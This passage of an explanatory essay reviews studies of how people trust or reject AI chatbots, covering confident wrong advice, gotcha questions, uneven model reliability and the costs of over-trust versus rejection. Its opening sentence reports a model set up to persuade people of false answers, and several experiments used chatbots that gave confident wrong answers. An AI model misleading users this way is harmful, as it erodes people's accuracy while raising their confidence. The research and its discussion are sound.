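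This model was trying to persuade people of false answers, which most chatbots don't do. But other experiments found the same problem without a persuasive conversation. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, like the one about the chair and the coat. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. Compared with people who had no AI, those who consulted the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half its answers were wrong. Paying people for accuracy and giving them immediate feedback raised the share of wrong advice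 they rejected from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender study finds*.

Another group used Step 3.5 Flash, a real model that usually got the chosen questions wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that people without AI answered 27% of the questions correctly and said they didn't know the answer to 44%. With the model, those figures dropped to 9% and 3%.

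Gotcha questions can help people judge a model because the person asking already knows the answer and gets immediate feedback. But people may trust the model too much when it passes. University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* describes a study in which 254 people had 551 conversations with a chatbot while looking for faults. Many used trick questions and took a lack of obvious errors as a sign of reliability. On average, trust rose whether or not they found a problem, even though about two conversations per person are far too few to rule out even a high failure rate. The participants also tended to look for blatant problems, such as political favoritism or help with crimes, and could easily miss subtler bias.

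### Whether the results apply to current models

Most of these experiments used old models or simulated tools. This is a bigger problem for judging whether people's reactions are mistaken than for describing those reactions, since the researchers often chose which errors to show. If current models failed mainly on questions that people find hard, it would be reasonable to use human difficulty to predict where they fail.

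The top models now get nearly all the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam right on a single run, so users should see fewer absurd mistakes than in 2023. But on CORE-100, GPT-5.4 still failed car wash-type questions more than half the time. The way people judge models may have changed too. Vafa and colleagues thought the human generalization function might shift as the public learned more about AI, and recommended measuring it again over time.

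*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) offers a theoretical reason why a model's reliability could stay uneven as it improves. Gans compares the model's knowledge to the supports of a bridge, and its unreliable areas to the long spans between them. If a bridge alternates between spans of 2 and 8 meters, the average span is 5 meters. But someone crossing it walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 meters. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. The argument assumes that improvements shorten all the spans in proportion, but developers can also add supports where the spans are longest, for example by training models on published failures.

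### Two opposite mistakes

People can reject a useful system because it made an absurd mistake, or trust it with easy tasks because it succeeded at hard ones. In Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment, someone who gave the AI all 20 final questions could expect about 13.2 right answers, while someone who gave it none could expect 10.1. The best plan would have yielded 14.4. Rejecting the AI was therefore the worse mistake in that experiment, though that would change if a wrong answer to an easy question did serious harm.

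Rejection is also harder to correct than excessive trust. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that someone who stops using an AI sees no more of its answers, so they get no evidence against their low opinion. Someone who trusts it too much keeps seeing its answers, but learns from them only if the errors are noticeable.

A published gotcha failure makes the first mistake more likely, especially among readers who have never used the model and have no successes to weigh against it. It can also help correct the second mistake. Someone who has read that AI solved a famous mathematics problem may assume that it can also plan an errand, and the car wash answer is a memorable counterexample. When a model passes a gotcha question, the result may persuade someone who had dismissed AI to reconsider, but it can also convince a trusting user that the model's answers don't need checking.
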